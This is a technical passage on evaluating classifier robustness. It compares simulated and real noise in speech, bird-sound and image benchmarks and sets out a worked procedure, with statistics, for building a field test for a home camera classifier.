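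For the simulated test set, the organisers used recordings of the same four speakers reading the same sentences in a soundproof booth. They used a headset microphone to estimate the speech in each noisy recording, subtracted that speech, and mixed the remaining noise with the booth recording at the original signal-to-noise ratio. This imitates the real recordings much more closely than ordinary corruption benchmarks, which add unrelated noise to unrelated clips.

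Even so, the simulation was too easy. The organisers' own neural network, using one microphone, had a word error rate of 33.4% on the real test set and 21.5% on the simulated one. On the development set, which teams used for tuning and which had four other speakers, the figures were much closer, at 16.1% and 14.3%. The size of the gap also depended on the place:

| Place | Real test set | Simulated test set |
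|---|---|---|
| Bus | 51.8% | 20.6% |
| Café | 34.7% | 23.8% |
| Pedestrian area | 27.2% | 21.7% |
| Street | 20.1% | 19.9% |

The bus was one of the easiest locations in the simulated recordings, where the café was hardest, but it was by far the hardest in the real ones. Using the simulated recordings to predict the error rate on a bus would have given a figure that was off by a factor of 2.5.

### What mixing leaves out

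Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, attribute most of the gap to the test speakers being less intelligible in noisy places than in the booth. The development speakers were about equally intelligible in both, which fits their smaller gap. Each set has four speakers, so the gap is hard to predict for a new group of users.

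People also adjust their speech to the place. Barker and colleagues noticed that speakers on the bus talked quietly, so that other passengers would not overhear or be disturbed. A later analysis, *The third 'CHiME' speech separation and recognition challenge* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2016), measured the background noise and found the bus clearly quieter than the other places. Yet the signal-to-noise ratio there was no better, probably because people spoke softly on the bus and raised their voices in the street. Another possibility is that the headset microphone picked up background noise, which would make the estimated ratios too high in loud places. If people did adjust their voices, even a test that sets the noise to its true loudness will have the wrong ratio unless the speech changes too.

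The bus also shook, which made the tablet hard to hold steady, and hard surfaces near the speaker probably reflected sound. The simulation followed the speaker's movements but left out reflections, because the organisers could not estimate them reliably from noisy recordings.

It also did not include broken equipment. To find faulty microphones, Barker and colleagues compared changes in loudness across the six channels in ten-millisecond steps. They counted a fault when a channel's highest correlation with any other was below 0.8. They left out the microphone on the back of the tablet, whose signal normally differs from the rest. The faults came mainly from loose connections and switches that reacted to vibration. They were absent in the booth and the cafés, and more frequent in the test set, which the organisers recorded last, after weeks of wear.

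These faults badly affected some sessions and left most untouched. When Barker and colleagues removed the faulty recordings, the error rate of the winning system fell from 5.8% to 4.7%. A large share of its errors had come from a single session. Benchmarks that imitate dropouts by silencing a random stretch of every clip spread the damage evenly over the test set, whereas a loose plug ruins one person's whole session.

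### Whether simulated noise ranked the systems correctly

The organisers ranked the systems by their results on the real test set and also published their results on simulated data. The table gives the word error rates (%) of six of the 25 systems, each named after the first author of its team's description.

| System | Real development set | Simulated test set | Real test set |
|---|---|---|---|
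| Yoshioka | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Hori | 4.6 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Pang | 7.1 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Bagchi | 9.0 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| Ma | 5.5 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| Baby | 12.9 | 6.9 | 23.1 |

Across all 25 systems, the correlation between simulated and real error rates was 0.67. The same system was best on both, but the order below it changed. Hori's system came second on real speech and would have come joint twelfth on simulated speech, while Pang's came second on simulated speech and joint fifteenth on real speech. Fifteen systems had simulated error rates between 6% and 10%, and their real error rates ranged from 9.1% to 23.1%. Barker and colleagues found no significant correlation among these fifteen, so the simulated test could separate good systems from poor ones but couldn't rank the good ones.

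Error rates on the real development recordings were a better guide to error rates on the real test set than error rates on the simulated test set were. Across the 24 systems with published figures on all three sets, the correlation with the real test set was 0.92 for the development set and 0.68 for the simulated set. This was the case even though the simulated set had the same speakers, sentences and noise as the real test set, while the development set shared none of the speakers.

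Errors on the simulated test set still helped predict errors on the real one, with a correlation of about 0.6 when development error is held constant. For example, Ma's system had the third-lowest error on the development set, but its simulated test error of 20.0% was a much better indication of its real test error.

These correlations need some caution. Many of the systems differed in general quality, and the published tables have no error rates on clean speech, so effective robustness can't be calculated. The teams also knew that real recordings would decide the ranking, and they tuned their systems for real speech. Barker and colleagues point out that the agreement might have been different if teams had tuned for simulated speech, as they did in earlier challenges. The systems also date from 2015, long before today's speech models.

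### Whether gains on simulated noise carried over

Vincent and colleagues ask whether a technique that lowers errors on simulated speech lowers them by a similar proportion on real speech. They argue against comparing absolute error rates because a person never says a sentence the same way twice. The next table gives word error rates in per cent for several methods of beamforming, which combines the microphone signals into one cleaner signal. The first three rows come from the development set and the last from the test set.

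| Method | Real, before → after | Errors removed | Simulated, before → after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-and-sum | 18.7 → 12.4 | 34% | 18.7 → 14.5 | 22% |
| Multichannel alignment | 18.7 → 10.7 | 43% | 18.7 → 12.5 | 33% |
| MVDR | 18.7 → 18.2 | 3% | 18.7 → 10.8 | 42% |
| Neural beamformer | 33.2 → 16.5 | 50% | 21.6 → 11.2 | 48% |

The neural beamformer removed about half of the errors on both real and simulated speech, although the two error rates were very different. Vincent and colleagues found that most changes to the sound features and the recognition network also had similar relative effects on both. For example, replacing a plain network with a more elaborate convolutional one removed 20% of the errors on real test speech and 23% on simulated speech.

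MVDR (minimum variance distortionless response) is the exception. On simulated speech it was the best of the five beamforming methods in that comparison, and on real speech it was the worst. It chooses a set of microphone weights *w* that lets through as little noise as possible while leaving sound from the speaker's direction unchanged:

$$\min_{w}\; w^{H}\Phi\,w \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{H}d = 1$$

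Here Φ describes the noise at the six microphones, *d* is the pattern of delays that a voice from the speaker's position should produce, and *H* denotes the conjugate transpose. In the simulation, sound travels in a straight line from the mouth to each microphone, so *d* is exactly right. In a real place, reflections from nearby surfaces alter the pattern, so part of the voice no longer matches *d* and the method suppresses it along with the noise. Versions that estimate the pattern from the recording worked about equally well on real and simulated speech.

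The missing reflections could also make simulated tests understate a method's benefit. Several teams used methods that remove echo. These helped on real speech but made little difference or even did harm on simulated speech, because the simulated speech had no echo to remove. Simulation can therefore overstate or understate a technique's benefit. In both cases, the cause was a property of real sound that the technique depended on and the simulation left out.

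Training on simulated noise carried over to real speech. When one team dropped the 1,600 real training sentences and kept only the simulated ones, its errors on real speech rose by only a relative 3% to 4%. Generating more simulated sentences, with the noise at varied loudness, reduced errors on both real and simulated speech. The results were less consistent for networks that separate speech from noise. One such network made fewer errors on real speech when trained on the real sentences alone (22.2%) than on real and simulated sentences together (26.3%).

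CHiME-4 reused the recordings, with separate tracks for one, two and six microphones. Its standard systems had much smaller gaps between real and simulated speech. With one microphone, the best system had an error rate of 23.7% on real speech and 20.8% on simulated speech. With six microphones, the rates were 11.5% and 10.9%. For the one- and two-microphone tracks, the organisers selected microphones that had worked properly, which probably explains part of the change. The nine systems, made up of three recognition models each tested with one, two and six microphones, ranked in the same order on real and simulated speech, except that two adjacent systems swapped places. However, the systems differ greatly in quality, which makes them easy to rank.

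### New places and new microphones

The CHiME recordings also allow a test of natural shift without any simulation in the test set. Vincent and colleagues trained a recognition network on three of the four places and tested it on real speech from the fourth. For comparison, they trained the same network on an equal amount of material from all four. These are the word error rates in per cent:

| Tested on | That place left out of training | All four places in training |
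|---|---|---|
| Bus | 35.5 | 32.8 |
| Café | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Pedestrian area | 15.7 | 13.5 |
| Street | 12.9 | 12.4 |

Leaving a place out of the training data worsened results by 0.5 to 2.8 points, and Vincent and colleagues consider only the loss on the bus more than negligible. The difference between places was far larger, with results on the bus about 20 points worse than on the street even when both were in the training data. Training on one microphone and testing on another also made little difference, except for the microphone on the back of the tablet. All six microphones were the same make, so this is weak evidence about phones from different manufacturers.

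Vincent and colleagues also tried to predict these results from the noise alone. They fitted a statistical model to the background noise in each recording and measured how well it described the noise in every other recording. This similarity measure had no meaningful relationship with recognition errors. Choosing noise recordings that resemble the target place on such a measure therefore gives benchmark builders little assurance that the test will be more realistic.

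### From directed bird recordings to field soundscapes

Bird sound classification is a harder test. Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues trained a network on Xeno-Canto, a public collection covering 10,932 species, in which people record one bird at a time, usually by pointing a microphone at it. They then tested the network on soundscapes, recordings from microphones that pick up everything around them (*In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation*, 2023). In soundscapes the birds are fainter, several may sing at once, and rain or wind often covers them. Each site also has only a fraction of the species, in different proportions, a change that no corruption imitates.

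Boudiaf and colleagues tested whether methods that adapt a trained model to unlabelled data work as well on naturally shifted audio as on image benchmarks. They compared seven existing methods or variants, most of them developed for images, with their own method, NOTELA. They adapted the network with each method on 75% of a site's recordings and measured its performance on the other 25%. They tuned the settings on one site, High Sierras, and tested on six others.

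The table compares the methods on these sites and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to small photographs. The CIFAR-10-C figures are accuracies at level 5. The bird figures are mean average precision, which measures how high a method ranks the species present in each recording among all species.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | High Sierras | Mean of six test sites | Test sites improved |
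|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.7 | 63.8 | 51.2 | |
| TENT | 82.7 | 53.5 | 39.8 | 0 of 6 |
| AdaBN | 80.1 | 53.0 | 41.9 | 0 of 6 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 83.9 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 4 of 6 |
| NRC | 80.6 | 66.1 | 51.5 | 5 of 6 |
| SHOT | 82.6 | 67.5 | 52.0 | 4 of 6 |
| Dropout student | 82.2 | 76.8 | 55.4 | 4 of 6 |
| DUST | 80.1 | 76.0 | 55.6 | 6 of 6 |
| NOTELA | 82.2 | 78.1 | 61.6 | 6 of 6 |

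On CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted photographs, every method raised accuracy by 23 to 27 points. On bird sound, both TENT, which makes a model's predictions more confident, and AdaBN, which only recomputes the network's normalisation statistics on the new data, lowered the score at all six sites. At one site, TENT lowered it from 53.0 to 20.2. The gain on CIFAR-10-C therefore did not predict the size or even the direction of the change on bird sound. The methods' ranking did not carry over either. The rank correlation between the eight methods' results on CIFAR-10-C and their mean results across the six sites is about −0.3, although the CIFAR-10-C results are so close together that their order means little.

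The ranking of methods on High Sierras was a much better guide, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. That comparison favours High Sierras, since it is the same kind of data and the researchers tuned the methods on it. Even so, pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own most likely answers, gained 8.2 points on High Sierras and lost 23.8 in Hawai'i. Results from one field site can indicate which methods tend to work, but they can't rule out a large loss at another site.

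TENT also improved accuracy on images that differ for natural reasons, from 23.2% to 28.8% on drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and from 21.7% to 27.6% on sketches. Each gain is about a fifth of the gain on CIFAR-10-C.

### Why adaptation failed on bird sound

Boudiaf and colleagues suggest that the number of labels is part of the cause. When a recording can contain any number of species, the network gives a separate probability *p*ₖ for each one, and the entropy that TENT minimises becomes

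$$H = -\sum_k \big[\,p_k \log p_k + (1-p_k)\log(1-p_k)\,\big].$$

This is zero if every *p*ₖ is zero, so the network can minimize it by predicting that no bird is present. A photograph classifier can't do this because its probabilities must add up to one. On the soundscapes, the network started with low probabilities for all species, and adaptation lowered them further.

Boudiaf and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only the recordings with a single annotated bird and making the probabilities add up to one. Pseudo-labelling then improved accuracy at all six sites. TENT improved it at two but reduced it sharply at the other four, for example from 33.5% to 5.4%. The number of labels is therefore only part of the problem. The soundscapes differ from CIFAR-10-C in many other ways, including the type of data, the uneven class sizes and the severity of the shift, so this experiment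 can't show that the natural origin of the shift caused the problem.

Shao and colleagues tested TENT, a method that adapts a model to unlabelled test data, on DHAuDS, their set of artificially corrupted sounds. TENT lowered the score in 14 of 16 comparisons, which combined two models, four datasets and two severity levels. On spoken words, where each clip has exactly one label, it cut the accuracy of the model AMAuT from 83% to 32%. On reef recordings, AMAuT's score fell from 0.74 to 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AMAuT did improve on human vocal sounds, from 78% to 84%.

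TENT thus failed on artificially corrupted sound as well as on real soundscapes. A corruption test on audio would have exposed this problem, which the corruption test on photographs did not. The type of data and model therefore seem at least as important as whether the shift is natural. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two studies used different networks and settings, and Shao and colleagues did not test their models on recordings from a new reef.

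NOTELA avoids some of these failures by using more than the network's own confidence. For each recording *i*, it builds a provisional label *y*ᵢ from the predicted probabilities *p*ᵢ and those of similar recordings:

$$y_i \propto p_i^{1/\alpha} \odot \exp\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j\Big)$$

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is above zero only if the two recordings are among each other's nearest neighbours in the network's internal features. The constant λ sets how much the neighbours count, α sets how soft the labels are, and ⊙ multiplies the two terms class by class. The network then trains to predict these labels while random parts of it are switched off. Without this random switching, the method scored 61.3 on High Sierras, below the 63.8 of the unadapted network.

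NOTELA raised the score at every test site, by 4 to 14 points. It ranked in the middle of the group on CIFAR-10-C, so a researcher choosing by that benchmark would have missed the method that worked best in the field. However, Boudiaf and colleagues designed NOTELA after seeing the other methods fail on bird sound, which gives it an advantage there.

### Fake speech in the laboratory and online

Laboratory results on fake speech detection leave performance in real conditions largely uncertain. Li and colleagues used a single dataset, WaveFake, to isolate the effect of their 18 corruptions. All its synthetic speech is based on one collection of recordings, LJSpeech, and comes from six types of speech generator. A recording collected online can differ in speaker, language, generator and editing, but the corruptions change only the editing. Li and colleagues note that detectors often fail on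 speech from generators absent from their training data.

They mention In-the-Wild, a dataset of real and synthetic speech collected online, but did not run their ten detectors on it. Their results can therefore show which kinds of processing disturb a detector, but not whether its accuracy, its rank or the benefit of training on corrupted speech would be the same online. The missing test matters more because the detectors' scores on clean WaveFake speech are near-perfect, and so differ too little to help predict performance elsewhere.

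Li and colleagues tested a detector already in use, which ElevenLabs offers for recognising speech from its own generator. They made ten speech samples for each corruption and severity level and counted a miss whenever the detector's verdict was "uncertain" or lower. Most corruptions had no effect or caused misses only at strong levels, where the sound was clearly worse. Changing the speed caused misses at every level. With ten samples per setting, the exact rates are rough, but a weakness at every level is unlikely to be chance. The test covers only edited speech from the company's own generator, so it does not measure how the detector handles fake speech from other sources.

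## Designing a test for a particular deployment

No published test set exactly matches a given deployment, so predicting whether a classifier will work there requires a test built for that deployment. Suppose a company wants to add activity recognition to a home camera with a microphone. The classifier chooses among ten household activities, such as cooking, vacuuming and washing up. The company trained it on YouTube clips, and its clean accuracy is 80%.

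### Step 1: List and sort the differences

The tester first writes down how recordings from the camera will differ from the training clips. Software can imitate most differences in signal quality but few in content.

| In the homes | Kind of difference | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Dim light in the evening | signal quality | darken the clips and add sensor noise |
| Slow upload | signal quality | re-encode at the camera's bit rate |
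| Fridge and extractor fan | signal quality | mix in recorded noise |
| Camera high in a corner | both | shrink the clips, collect field clips |
| Unfamiliar kitchens and appliances | content | field clips |
| Older residents who move slowly | content | field clips |
| A television showing someone cooking | content | field clips |
| Hours in which nothing happens | class proportions | field clips |

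A camera in a high corner counts as both a content change and a corruption because it changes the viewpoint and makes the person smaller, which leaves fewer pixels for each hand. If most of the differences on the list are content changes, the company should spend its money on field recordings and run only a short corruption test.

### Step 2: Collect a small labelled field sample

*RealDESED* (2026), a dataset of household sounds, is a model for collecting test recordings. Each participant in a university course recorded eight to ten scenes of 15 to 35 seconds at home. They logged the recording device, whether it stood still or moved, the surroundings and all audible sounds, including those outside the target classes. A tester can use such a log to check whether errors cluster in one kind of room or on one device. The scenes are not a random sample of home life, however, because the participants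 recorded them for the dataset.

Purely random sampling can produce too few clips of brief activities. If a household spends 15 minutes a day washing up, only about four of 400 randomly timed clips will show it. The company can instead collect similar numbers of clips per activity and weight the results by how much time each activity takes. It also needs clips in which none of the ten activities occurs, since a classifier that must always choose one of the ten will get all of these wrong.

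The standard error shows how precise the measured accuracy will be. For *n* independent clips and an accuracy *p*, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 70% accuracy, 400 independent clips give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If the clips come from 40 videos, one per home, and the classifier gets either all or none of each video's clips right, there are really only 40 observations. The standard error is then 7.2 points. Most real samples lie in between. With *m* clips per video and a correlation ρ between the results for clips from the same video, the effective number of clips is

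$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The table gives the standard error at 70% accuracy, in percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large.

| Sample | Clips independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | Clips all alike (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 homes, 10 clips each | 2.3 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| 40 homes, 20 clips each | 1.6 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 80 homes, 5 clips each | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

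At ρ = 0.3, doubling the number of clips per home barely reduces the error, while spreading the same 400 clips over twice as many homes cuts it by almost a quarter. The company should therefore recruit more homes before it asks for more clips from each. It also needs some extra homes for setting the corruptions in step 3, so that the final score comes from homes that weren't used to design the test.

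### Step 3: Match the corruptions to the field

The next task is to measure the signal in the field recordings. The video file gives the bit rate, and the time stamps of the frames reveal dropped frames that the nominal frame rate hides. Picture brightness is a poor measure of light, because automatic exposure brightens dim scenes at the cost of more noise or blur. The camera's log of exposure time and sensitivity is better. For sound, the tester can compare the power during an activity with the power just before it:

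$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{during}} - P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

If the power is 0.011 while someone vacuums and 0.001 just before, the vacuum contributes 0.010, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB. This calculation assumes that the background stays steady, so it fails if a television comes on as the vacuuming starts.

Suppose most clips from the homes have an SNR between 4 and 16 dB. A benchmark with levels of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB would have only one level in that range. A better test would pair each test clip with a random field recording and give the clip that recording's SNR, bit rate, frame rate and light level. This preserves combinations that occur in the homes, such as dim evening scenes with a television on. Drawing each value separately would create many combinations that rarely occur there.

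The signal-to-noise ratio set in the mixing software may differ from the one the classifier receives. If a YouTube clip already has background noise at a ratio of 10 dB, adding noise at a nominal 10 dB lowers the ratio to about 7 dB. Rooms also change the ratio. *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for recognising speech from a distance, uses the ratio measured after simulating the room and the device, because echoes build up differently in each room and the ratio set at the source predicts the final one poorly. Its simulated device removes sound below 70 Hz and adds a faint hiss, which counts as noise in the ratio.

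For pictures, *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in photographs, matches some corruptions to field data. It keeps the contrast and colour of simulated rain, and the brightness and colour of simulated snow, within the ranges measured in photographs of real bad weather. It simulates low light by reducing the exposure to 60%, 40% and 20%, with more grain at each step. It sets the length of motion blur relative to the distance between neighbouring heads, so that the blur suits both sparse and dense crowds. The company could likewise scale blur to the height of the person in the frame.

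Hasan and Peng did not test whether errors on their simulated rain match errors in real rain, and left validation on naturally degraded pictures to future work. Matching real conditions on a few measurements does not guarantee that the errors will match, as the darkened HMDB51 clips and the noise comparisons on the CHiME recordings showed. The simulation therefore needs to be checked against the real device.

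### Step 4: Pass known clips through the real device

For this check, the tester plays labelled clips to the device, records what comes out, and compares the classifier's accuracy on the recordings with its accuracy on the simulated versions of the same clips. The clips are already labelled, so the only extra work is recording them.

Changing only the recording device can greatly lower a classifier's score. Ryu, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Microphone Conversion*, recorded 75 types of sound, 50 of them played through a loudspeaker, on 18 devices at once in an echo-free room. They trained a classifier on the iPhone 14 recordings and scored it by F1, which accounts for both missed sounds and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. It scored 0.98 on the iPhone, 0.71 on an iPad, 0.41 on a Galaxy S22 phone and 0.25 on a Galaxy tablet. The 0.98 is probably too high, because the training and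 validation segments came from the same sounds. But a classifier trained on the Galaxy tablet's recordings scored 0.985 on that tablet, so its recordings still contained the information needed to classify the sounds.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training sounds raised the average score on six other devices from 0.50 to 0.71. Converting the training sounds with networks that imitate each device's microphone raised it to 0.91. Noise therefore reproduces only part of what a microphone and its software do to a recording, and a test for the home camera made of YouTube sound plus kitchen noise could miss the largest signal problem.

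The equipment can be simple. Zewail, Ehab and colleagues (2026), in *On-Edge Acoustic Continual Anomaly Detection*, played 182 recordings of normal and faulty machines through a laptop's speakers to two small circuit boards 30 centimetres away in a quiet room. The boards had different microphones but ran the same network, and they classified 160 and 162 recordings correctly. Their accuracy differed by at most about six percentage points on any one machine type, or two recordings out of 34. The paper notes that the loudspeaker alters the sound and that the boards didn't pick up the vibration they would receive if attached to a machine. It doesn't report accuracy on the original files, so readers can't tell how much the playback reduced accuracy.

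A good reference microphone beside the camera would help separate these effects. Any loss between the original file and the reference recording comes mostly from the loudspeaker and the room, while any further loss comes from the camera's microphone and software. The tester should play the clips at the loudness measured in the homes, since devices can distort loud sounds. Impulse responses cannot capture such non-linear effects, so *HIDVAS* (2026), a dataset for hearing aids, supplements them with speech and music played through real loudspeakers. It leaves two seconds of silence between files so that one does not run into the next.

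For video, the simplest check is to send stored clips through the camera's own encoder, the home network and the company's server. This covers compression, lost packets and dropped frames but skips the lens and the sensor. To include them, the tester has to film a screen or a print.

For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room. They photographed each one with the ceiling lamps on and off, at automatic exposure and at 27 or 64 manual settings. They waited one second after changing a setting, seven after changing the lighting and ten after changing the picture. They then cropped each photograph to the picture, and three people checked that the crops were consistent. This produced 202,000 photographs. A screen emits its own light, though, so a lamp does not change its appearance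 the way it changes that of a real kitchen.

*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) used printed pictures instead, and more kinds of lighting. Its 192,000 photographs were used to test Lens, a method that chooses camera settings based on the classifier's confidence. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues reprinted 20 of the same source pictures and photographed them in four ways. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 classifiers, in per cent.

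| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 28.4 | 49.0 |
| Print about 2 cm wide | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Same print, camera zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| Print about 13 cm wide | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Same print, camera zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 |

Print size changed accuracy by more than 25 points, and Lens lost its advantage in all four new versions. It also had no advantage in a small trial with four real objects, where automatic exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. Yuan and colleagues could not establish why the original benchmark was so much harder. The camera may have set its exposure for the white page around a small picture, which left the picture too dark.

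The print size also changed the ranking of models. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix ranked fourth of the 12 classifiers on the small prints and tenth on the large ones. The test used only twenty pictures, but it suggests that recapturing images can introduce faults of its own. In the home-camera test, a person on the screen should cover as many pixels in the camera's image as a person in the real room does. A few volunteers should also perform the activities in front of the camera, to check whether the screen itself affects the results.

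### Step 5: Compare several models on each kind of data

The tester now runs the classifier and its competitors on four kinds of clips. The network should run in the form the camera will use. Hasan and Peng found that converting counting networks to 8-bit numbers, a common way to fit them onto small devices, changed their rankings under corruption. If the system will adapt to unlabelled recordings after installation, the clips it adapts on should be separate from those used to score it, as in the design by Shao and colleagues.

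For the company's classifier, the results might look like this:

| Clips | Accuracy | Drop | Likely cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test clips | 80% | | |
| Same clips, simulated corruptions | 72% | 8 | faults that the simulation covers |
| Same clips, passed through the camera | 69% | 3 | faults that the simulation missed, or that the screen and loudspeaker added |
| Clips from the homes | 55% | 14 | mainly content and class proportions |

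The first two drops are fairly precise because they come from comparing results on the same clips. The third comes from comparing results on different clips, and its margin of error is about nine points if the field sample has ten clips from each of 40 homes and ρ = 0.3. The tester should weight the ten activities equally in all four rows before attributing the third drop to content, since a different mix of activities can lower accuracy on its own.

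Two models are easier to compare if both classify the same field clips. Suppose model A alone is right on 48 of the 400 clips and model B alone on 30. Model A then leads by 18/400, or 4.5 points. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the standard error of the lead is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,} = 2.2 \text{ points},$$

so the margin of error is about 4.3 points and the lead barely exceeds it. This assumes independent clips. With ten clips per home the margin is probably wider, and resampling whole homes will show by how much.

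Testing whether corruption scores rank models correctly requires many models. With eight, the rank correlation between corrupted and field accuracy must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.6 falls short, because unrelated rankings would agree or disagree that strongly roughly one time in eight. The threshold falls to 0.59 with 12 models and 0.45 with 20, while with five models only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant. A correlation below the threshold means there are too few models to tell whether the corruption test is useful. Several versions of one network add less information than the same number of unrelated networks, because they tend to fail on the same clips.

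Since clean accuracy alone can produce a high correlation, the tester should also correlate the residuals, the part of each score that clean accuracy does not explain, much as with effective robustness. This second correlation follows directly from the three ordinary ones:

$$r_{cf\cdot a} = \frac{r_{cf} - r_{ca}\,r_{fa}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ca}^2)(1-r_{fa}^2)}}$$

If corrupted and field accuracy correlate at 0.85, and each correlates with clean accuracy at 0.90, their partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy is only 0.21. With eight models, it would have to exceed about 0.75 to count as evidence that the corruption test adds anything to clean accuracy as a predictor of field accuracy.

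### Step 6: State the claims that the results allow

Each claim about the camera depends on a different part of the test:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The classifier gets about 55% of clips right in homes like these, give or take nine points | the field sample |
| Model A is better than model B in these homes | a lead larger than its margin, in homes that played no part in choosing the models |
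| Halving the bit rate costs four points | the same clips at both bit rates, confirmed through the camera |
| Corruption scores can replace field tests for later models | a correlation above the threshold after allowing for clean accuracy |
| The camera will work as well abroad, or in winter | a new field sample |

The meaning of "like these" in the first claim depends on how the company found its volunteers. If they are all employees, the sample probably contains few older residents, and the result is weak evidence about that group.

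### How such tests go wrong

**Corruptions that resemble the training data.** A gain on corrupted clips but not on field clips is a sign that the test corruptions resemble the training data. When Baek and colleagues added DeepAugment and AugMix to the training of a ResNet-50, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on their recaptured photographs. Training on some of the recaptured photographs worked better. It gave 55.8% accuracy on the recaptured test photographs, compared with 49.6% from training on ordinary pictures alone.

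The overlap score of Laugros and colleagues puts a number on the resemblance between two corruptions, 1 and 2:

$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)} - R_2^{\text{std}}}{R_2^{(2)} - R_2^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_1^{(2)} - R_1^{\text{std}}}{R_1^{(1)} - R_1^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

*R* is the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps under corruption. The subscript is the corruption used in the test, and the superscript is the one used in training, with "std" for a network trained on clean data. Suppose the standard network keeps 60% under both fan hum and running water. A network trained on hum keeps 80% under hum and 75% under water, and one trained on water keeps 80% under water and 70% under hum. The two fractions are 0.75 and 0.5, so the overlap is about 0.63. If the company trained its classifier on hum, a test with running water would be far from independent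 of that training.

If the company picks the training settings that score best on the corrupted test set, the winning score will tend to be too high. Suppose eight versions of a network are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.3 points. The best score will on average be about 3.3 points too high if the errors are independent, and somewhat less if they are similar. Choosing this way can also make the product worse. When He and colleagues trained a video-language model at a high learning rate, training for two passes through the data rather than half a pass raised its score by 1.7 points on held-out corrupted clips but lowered it by 2.8 on real driving footage. The company can detect this problem by setting aside some field clips and checking whether the gap between the corrupted and field scores widens as tuning continues. The final score should come from clips recorded in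 a separate group of homes.

Failures on field clips with a good signal are a sign of a content shift, which corruptions don't simulate. If the classifier gets 80% of the original test clips right but only 58% of the bright, quiet, lightly compressed clips from the homes, poor signal quality can't explain most of the loss. Errors will often cluster in certain homes or activities, and the log from step 2 helps to identify the reason, such as an unfamiliar type of cooker. Making the corruptions stronger until the simulated accuracy also falls to 55% would produce only a coincidental match, and the test would then favour models that resist noise over models that recognise the cooker.
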